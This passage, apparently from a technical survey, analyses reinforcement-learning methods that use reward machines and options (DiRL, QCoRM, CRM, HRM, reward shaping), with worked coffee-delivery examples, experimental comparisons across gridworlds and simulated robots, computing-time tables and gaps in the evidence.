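Under their theorem, the resulting policy earns the same expected return as the best policy over individual actions. The theorem holds, for example, if every step has a finite negative reward, every automaton weight is positive, and the episode ends only when the task is complete. The agent must also be able to complete the task from every automaton state by reaching subgoals alone.

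These conditions exclude the usual reward machine for the coffee task, where breaking a decoration ends the episode. The designer has to replace that ending with a penalty, and the agent will then step on a decoration whenever the shortcut saves more than the penalty takes away. The equality also seems to need either a deterministic environment or an agent that can switch options midway. In the example with the sliding first step, all the listed conditions can hold, but an agent that must finish each option still takes 7.5 steps on average instead of 3.

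The single-state condition fails for most robots, because the state includes speed. Araki and colleagues tested a simulated two-link arm and a pick-and-place arm, with spherical regions as subgoals. Their method learned about ten times faster than deep QRM, but QRM eventually earned a higher return, because it could learn to swing through one region towards the next. Some of the difference in learning speed arose because the options earned a reward at every subgoal, while QRM earned one only for finishing the task.

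### Training each option from where the last one stops

DiRL, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues introduced in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), turns a task into a graph whose vertices stand for regions of the environment. It combines reinforcement learning with Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths:

1. Pick the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start.
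2. Take the states in which the agent arrives when it follows that path's policies.
3. From those states, train one policy for each outgoing edge to maximise the probability of reaching the next region.
4. Use the success probabilities to set the edge costs, and continue until a final vertex has a path.

If an edge that succeeds with probability p has weight −log p, adding weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the one most likely to succeed. Suppose the agent reaches coffee machine A 95% of the time and the office from there 60% of the time, while it reaches coffee machine B 90% of the time and the office from there 90% of the time. The path through A succeeds 57% of the time and the path through B 81%, so DiRL picks B if each machine has its own vertex. If the machines shared one vertex, the coffee policy would go to A, as in HRM, because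 A is easier to reach.

DiRL passes information only forwards. If a robot reaches a turning point at full speed, DiRL trains the next policy to cope with that speed but never trains the earlier policy to slow down. It also keeps only the lowest-cost path to each vertex, even if a slightly less reliable one would leave the robot better placed for the next stage. Minimising the path cost therefore maximises only a lower bound on the probability of success. The objective also doesn't depend on the number of steps, so if both coffee machines are perfectly reliable, the 9-step and 13-step deliveries are equally good.

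### Adjusting subtask rewards by episode length

QCoRM, an algorithm by Levina and colleagues, also sends information backwards. It learns one policy per subtask and a table η(u) of the expected number of steps from each machine state u to the end of the task. When several subtasks are open, the agent picks the one with the lowest η. The reward for completing a subtask depends on how long the whole episode took, so the agent delays updates that use this reward until the episode ends.

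Let K be the length of the episode and K_τ the number of steps spent on subtask τ. The algorithm keeps running estimates of the shortest episode, K_min, and of the subtask's duration under the best overall policy, K_best. It then computes

δ = max(K_best − K_τ, K − K_min)

If ordinary steps earn no reward, the reward for completing the subtask is R when δ = 0 and γ^(δ+1) R otherwise. If ordinary steps carry penalties, the formula adds a term based on the worst possible step.

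In the coffee example, suppose the estimates are already right, with K_min = 9 and K_best = 5 for the coffee. Fetching the nearer coffee gives δ = max(5 − 3, 13 − 9) = 4 and, with R = 1, a reward of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Its return is 0.81 × 0.59 ≈ 0.48, below the 0.66 for the farther coffee, so the option now chooses the farther coffee, which makes the whole delivery shorter.

Levina and colleagues claim that this reward preserves the global optimality of tabular Q-learning. QCoRM reached optimal policies in their tabular experiments, but the proof relies on assumptions that don't hold in every task.

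The agent first has to find the shortest episode, but an agent that uses the nearer coffee is stuck at 13 steps. Both of its subtasks are already as short as possible, so it can't improve in the way the proof describes, where each subtask keeps getting shorter and the episode shrinks with them. Only random exploration can produce a 9-step episode, and one such episode lowers K_min only from 13 to 12.98 at the learning rate of 0.005 used in the tabular experiments. If a negative δ counts as 0, the nearer coffee keeps the higher return until K_min falls below 12, which takes about 58 such episodes.

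Stages of a task that need the same subtask share one policy for it, which can rule out the optimal policy. For example, suppose a corridor has one coffee machine 2 cells west of the office, another 4 cells east of it, and a laboratory 2 cells east of the second machine. The agent starts at the office and has to bring one coffee back there, then another to the laboratory. The best plan uses the western machine first and the eastern one second, for 4 + 6 = 10 steps. But both trips start at the office, so a shared coffee policy picks the same machine both times, which takes 14 steps with either machine. CRM keeps separate entries for the two stages and can learn the 10-step plan. The logical options framework also shares its options, but each one leads to a single state, so the best route doesn't depend on what comes next.

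Chance also distorts K_min, the estimate of the shortest episode's length, because the algorithm updates it only after episodes that are at least as short. On a slippery floor where each step succeeds 80% of the time, a 9-step route takes 11.25 steps on average. The estimate drifts towards 9, which the agent achieves in only 13% of its attempts, so the algorithm penalises most episodes of the best policy.

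All the experiments used a fixed starting position. With several starting positions, K_min settles on the length of the shortest episode from the best one. Suppose that length is 9, with K_best = 5. From a more distant start, the agent can fetch coffee after 3 steps and finish after 22, or fetch it after 6 and finish after 20. The rewards are 0.9¹⁴ and 0.9¹², so the returns of the coffee option are 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19 and 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17, and the agent learns the slower, 22-step route. Estimating K_min separately for each starting position would avoid this error.

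The method also assumes that the agent receives no positive reward along the way and that a shorter episode is always better. When durations are random, minimising the average number of steps can differ from maximising the discounted return. A route that takes 5 or 15 steps with equal probability averages 10 steps, but at γ = 0.9 its expected return is 0.44, compared with 0.43 for a route that always takes 9. QCoRM's higher policy chooses the second route because it compares average step counts, while CRM would learn to take the first.

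## Measured gains in learning speed and their cost

In 2022 Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM, HRM and shaping with the cross-product baseline in two gridworlds, a world of moving balls and a simulated robot. CRM and HRM beat the baseline in every experiment. CRM ended with the best policy in all but one experiment, while HRM usually learned faster at first but settled on a worse policy. Other groups found a different ranking for tasks with many subtasks and for environments that start differently in every episode.

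### Two gridworlds

The office experiment has four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, visit four locations, and deliver both coffee and mail. Breaking a decoration ends the episode in every task. The agent works on the tasks in turn, one episode each. Every method builds on tabular Q-learning with a discount factor γ = 0.9, a learning rate α = 0.5, initial Q-values of 2, and a random action on 10% of steps. The score is the average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1.

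Over 60 runs per method, the median CRM agent quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally, far ahead of the baseline. HRM did better than CRM early on but levelled off below the optimum. Shaping improved the baseline and CRM but made HRM worse, probably because each option ends where the potential isn't zero.

This setup favours CRM and HRM because every step trains the agent for all four tasks at once. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore ran 60 more trials with only the hardest task, delivering both items. CRM still beat the baseline, but by less. The 2018 experiments had all involved several tasks, which led some readers to think the method worked only in that setting.

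The second gridworld resembles the game Minecraft, with an agent that collects raw materials and uses tools to make ten objects. To make a bridge, for example, it needs iron and wood, in either order, and then a factory. Each method ran six times on each of ten random maps. The methods ranked in the same order as in the office gridworld, but the baseline fell much further behind. The tasks are longer and the rewards sparser, and Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone "hopeless" there.

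These results appear as learning curves, without a speed-up factor. In the office comparisons by Trapasso and colleagues, counterfactual updates alone cut the number of steps Q-learning needed by a factor of 1.5 to 6.

### How the metric changes the gap

How far HRM falls short depends on how it is scored. Suppose an optimal policy completes a task in 100 steps and HRM's policy takes 104, and each receives a reward of 1 at the end. The table extends an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues.

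| Score, relative to the optimal policy | HRM's result |
|---|---|
| Total reward per episode | 1.00 |
| Average reward per step | 0.96 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.8 | 0.41 |

HRM's policy takes four extra steps, so its relative discounted return is γ⁴, whether the task takes 9 steps or 900. Reward per step, however, depends on the length of the delay relative to the whole task. In the earlier example with two coffee machines, HRM takes 13 steps instead of 9, so it scores 9/13, or about 0.69, by reward per step and 0.66 by discounted return. The two scores are close on that short task but differ widely on the long one.

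Toro Icarte and colleagues used the discounted score in 2018 and switched to reward per step in 2022, so gaps between curves aren't comparable across the two papers. They prefer reward per step because it doesn't depend on γ.

However, the agents are trained to maximise discounted return, which can rank policies differently from reward per step when durations are random. In the earlier example, one route takes 5 or 15 steps with equal probability, and the other always takes 9. At γ = 0.9 the random route has the higher discounted return, so CRM would learn it. But that route averages 10 steps, so it earns only 90% as much reward per step as the other. An agent that had learned the best policy for discounted return would therefore appear to be 10% short of the optimum.

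If every success gives a reward of 1 however long it takes, the 9-step and 13-step deliveries get the same total reward per episode. Total reward is therefore a poor test of whether HRM's options are short-sighted.

### Moving balls and a running robot

The water world, with its moving coloured balls, has continuous positions and velocities, so Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced the Q-table with a deep Q-network. They generated 10 maps and ran each method twice on each map. A score of 1 here means the best result any run achieved, which may be below the true optimum.

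With ten tasks to learn, CRM performed best. HRM again learned faster at first but ended with lower performance. Adding shaping lowered the performance of all three methods, although it had helped the baseline and CRM in the gridworlds. CRM also found the best policies when the agent's only task was to touch red, green and blue balls in order without touching any other colour.

The robot experiments use HalfCheetah, the six-jointed simulated runner, with DDPG as the learning algorithm and 20 runs per method. In the first task, the robot has 1,000 steps to run back and forth between points A and B as often as it can. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps per episode and HRM about 6. Plain DDPG did no better than random, even after 30 million steps.

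Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to suit HRM. The robot runs in one direction past points B, C, D and E to F, and it receives a reward of 1,000 only at F. HRM learned to reach F in under 90 steps. CRM needed about 120 steps in its successful runs, and its other runs didn't reach F reliably.

Two differences between the tasks explain the reversal. The first is how often a method receives a reward. In the lap task, a robot trying to reach B may reach A by accident, and CRM can use that step to learn about the stage where A is the target. In the chain task, the robot can't skip a point, so counterfactual updates rarely produce a new reward. HRM gives the robot a bonus at each of the five points, so HRM can start learning as soon as the robot reaches B.

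The tasks also differ in what the robot should do when it reaches a point. To complete a lap, it must turn round, and HRM's options overshoot the turning points. In the chain task, it keeps going in the same direction, so running at full speed to C is also a good start to the run to D, and a sequence of short-sighted options comes close to the best overall policy.

These results suggest that counterfactual updates help most when the agent often triggers events out of order. Options appear to help most when the fastest way to finish one stage also leaves the agent well placed for the next.

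### Two to eight subtasks in any order

Levina and colleagues tested the methods on tasks whose parts the agent can complete in any order. They call the method with counterfactual updates "CRM" and the cross-product baseline "QRM", although elsewhere QRM is the 2018 algorithm that updates every machine state. A reader who mistakes their QRM for the 2018 algorithm would conclude that counterfactual updates perform far worse than they do.

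They ran each algorithm with 10 random seeds, for at most a million steps and 40 hours. They also tested DiRL, which trains each option from the states where the previous one stops, and their own QCoRM, which adjusts the reward for a subtask according to the length of the whole episode. The table summarises the results for three of the four domains.

| Task | QCoRM | CRM | HRM | DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
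| Collect 2 boxes | Optimal | Converged after QCoRM | Converged fastest | Suboptimal |
| Collect 8 boxes | Optimal | Converged after QCoRM, with merged machine states | Failed | Failed |
| Bring coffee to 3 offices | Best | Second to QCoRM | Suboptimal | Converged |
| Bring coffee to 6 offices | Best | Second to QCoRM | Suboptimal | Failed |
| Touch 3 or 5 balls | Converged fastest | Second to QCoRM | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |

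The baseline was the slowest method in the office. In the water world it came after HRM but ahead of DiRL.

The box results show how the number of machine states limits CRM and HRM. N unordered subtasks need up to 2^N machine states, one for each set of completed subtasks, and can be tried in up to N! orders. The agent in this task can carry only one box at a time, so the machine also records whether it is carrying one. Even after merging states with the same remaining work, the machine has 2(2^N − 1) non-terminal states, which is 6 for two boxes and 510 for eight.

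On the 10 × 10 grid, CRM's table for eight boxes has 510 × 100 × 4 = 204,000 entries. QCoRM learns one policy for each box and one for the station, so its nine tables have 3,600 entries in total. It also stores one number per machine state, an estimate of the remaining steps.

Without merging, the machines for more than five boxes didn't fit in the available 16 GiB of memory. Merging also helped CRM learn faster in the box task but made little difference in the office, where nothing vanishes.

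HRM may have failed with eight boxes because of the number of options, though Levina and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The merged machine has 1,279 edges that make progress, so HRM has to train 1,279 options and learn when to choose each. With two boxes, HRM had only seven options and was the fastest method.

The fourth domain is HalfCheetah, where the robot must visit three or four positions in any order. The robot learns with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and receives a reward of 1,000 at each position it still has to visit. With three positions, QCoRM at first learned more slowly than CRM. QCoRM delays the updates for completed subtasks until the episode ends, which matters more when the robot receives a penalty at every step. With four positions, only QCoRM succeeded. The baseline and DiRL failed on both tasks.

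In an ablation, Levina and colleagues replaced QCoRM's adjusted rewards with a fixed reward of 1 for each subtask. The agent then converged to worse policies in the water world, and the HalfCheetah robot learned to reach the leftmost position without slowing down, a fault that HRM's options also had in the lap task.

The gridworld results are hard to compare with those from 2022 because Levina and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.00001 for tabular Q-learning, while Toro Icarte and colleagues used 0.5. If 0.00001 isn't a misprint, 1,000 updates move a Q-table entry only 1% of the way to a fixed target. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but the number of steps each one needed is a poor guide to how many a well-tuned agent would need.

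### Shaping and options on many maps

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared three versions of QRM (in the term's original sense): one without shaping, one with a potential based on the shortest path to acceptance, and one with a potential based on the longest path that doesn't repeat a state. They also tested a hierarchy with one option for each condition on the automaton's edges. They ran each method 20 times, both with hand-written automata and with automata learned during training.

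In the office world, each run used 50 random floor plans, so the agents couldn't succeed by learning just one layout. Both kinds of shaping sped up convergence. The longest-path version was faster, except when the task was to visit four locations in order, where there is only one path and both versions give the same potentials.

The coffee task shows why the longest path works better. On some floors the coffee and the office share a cell, so the automaton has a direct edge from the start to acceptance. The potential is the number of automaton states, four, minus the distance. With γ = 0.99 the shaping rewards are:

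| Step | Shortest path | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without coffee | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Fetch coffee | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wait with coffee | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Deliver coffee | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When the two places are in different cells, the shortest-path version rewards fetching coffee no more than waiting, because it is based on the direct edge, which the agent cannot take. The longest-path version does reward the pick-up.

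However, the comparison tests more than potential-based shaping. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give failure states a distance of about a million, since no path leads from them to acceptance. Under their formula, the shaped agent loses about 990,000 for breaking a decoration, while the unshaped agent loses nothing. On a deterministic floor with a safe route, this penalty doesn't change the best route, but it could account for part of the faster learning. The shaping also violates the rule that terminal states have a potential of 0, so it could change the optimal policy on a slippery floor.

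Their crafting world has no failure states, so this problem does not arise. Agents without shaping began improving earlier, but the shaped agents later overtook them and reached the goal sooner. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that shaping made the agents explore more, which took longer on a 39 × 39 grid. This explanation fits the earlier analysis of initial values, since their entries start at 0 and their potentials are positive.

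In the water world, shaping made almost no difference. The options did better than QRM, especially on a task that required touching four balls in order. Different setups may explain why CRM ended ahead of HRM in the 2022 results. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues placed the balls at random at the start of every episode, whereas the 2018 experiments with QRM used a fixed map. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used a fixed map, QRM also learned the four-ball task quickly.

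They considered two explanations for QRM's difficulty with random starts. The first is that QRM discards its Q-functions when the agent learns a new automaton, while the hierarchy keeps its options. But QRM also did worse with a hand-written automaton that never changed, so this can't be the main cause. They think the second is more likely, that an option is easier to learn because it pursues one target, while QRM's network has to find the best overall action for every arrangement of the balls.

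All these experiments measure performance by total reward per episode. This score shows that the options learned to complete the tasks earlier in training, but not whether they took longer routes.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tests its method with and without reward shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards to guide it through the automaton. On a task with three subtasks in sequence, the agent converged in 75 episodes with shaping. Without shaping, it averaged 5.67% on the success measure over the same number of episodes, though it eventually reached a similar maximum.

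That result covers one task and one learning algorithm, so it doesn't give a speed-up that would carry over to other tasks.

### Computing time

CRM and HRM need fewer environment steps, but each step takes more computation. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average times for a training run:

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
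| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, chain | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

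The gridworld runs used one processor core, and the others used one GPU. Shaping raised CRM's time on the single office task only slightly, from 11.9 to 12.1 seconds.

In the tabular setting, CRM makes one update per machine state and HRM makes one per option, so most of the extra time comes from the additional updates. The machine for delivering coffee and mail has four non-terminal states, and HRM trains five options for it. On this task, CRM took 4.8 times as long as the baseline and HRM took 6.4 times as long. The four office tasks have 12 non-terminal states in total, and CRM took 11 times as long as the baseline. The ten crafting tasks have about 42, judging from their descriptions, and CRM took 38 times as long.

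This relationship is weaker with neural networks because a GPU processes many samples in parallel. The ten water world tasks have about 77 non-terminal machine states by the same count, yet CRM took only 7.5 times as long as the baseline. On HalfCheetah, HRM ran faster than the baseline in both tasks, and CRM ran faster in one. Creating extra samples can't by itself explain a shorter run, so these figures don't reliably predict how long the methods would take on other robots.

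Computation still grows quickly when subtasks are unordered. The task of touching five balls in any order requires 31 non-terminal machine states, one for each set of balls touched so far except the complete set. Levina and colleagues multiply CRM's batch size by this number, so a batch of 32 samples becomes 992. For QCoRM they multiply it by the number of subtasks, which gives 160. In their measurements, the running times of CRM and HRM grew exponentially with the number of subtasks, while QCoRM's grew linearly. The versions of CRM and HRM with unmerged machines exceeded the time limit on large tasks.

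The baseline's time also grew exponentially in the gridworlds, because its table has entries for every machine state. The time hardly changed with neural networks, because the network's size doesn't depend on the task.

Counterfactual updates (CRM) can take longer than the baseline on a small task with a fast simulator, even though they need fewer steps. For delivering coffee and mail, Trapasso and colleagues found that CRM reduced the steps needed by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9. If each step takes 4.8 times as long, the baseline finishes first. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different programs and maps.

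A slow environment reverses the result. If a physical robot needs 0.1 seconds per step and one table update takes 10 microseconds, making 12 updates instead of one lengthens each step by about 0.1%, so nearly all of the saving in steps becomes a saving in time. Extra computing is also worthwhile when the baseline can't find the reward at all, as in the lap task.

### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these results come from a few simulated environments. Many papers reuse the office, the crafting grid, the water world and HalfCheetah, often with the same tasks. These environments have clear events and small reward machines, which suit the methods. The comparisons are also sensitive to setup details, such as random starting positions in the water world. Levina and colleagues fixed the agent's starting position in all their experiments, so their results don't show how well the learned policies handle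 other starts.

The summary statistics can hide failures. Toro Icarte and colleagues plot the median run with the 25th and 75th percentiles for their gridworlds, and Levina and colleagues plot the same statistics. If one run in five never learned the task, all three curves could still look good. For a practitioner who can do only one long training run, the share of failed runs may matter more than the median.

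In the 2022 experiments, people also wrote the machines by hand and chose which options HRM could leave out. The learning curves don't include this work. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured how long it takes to learn the automaton from recorded events instead. Their program took an average of 0.4 seconds for the coffee task and 163 seconds for visiting four locations in order. For the hardest crafting task, which has five subgoals, it took 6,179 seconds in the runs that finished, and 9 of the 20 runs hit the time limit. When the program found an automaton, the agents performed about as well as those with a hand-written one.

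Toro Icarte and colleagues also assume that the labelling function never makes a mistake, an assumption they call unrealistic for many real-world problems. Parac and colleagues dropped this assumption and learned the machines from noisy labels. Their agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. But they trained with PPO and without counterfactual updates, so their results don't show how much of CRM's advantage would remain with noisy labels.
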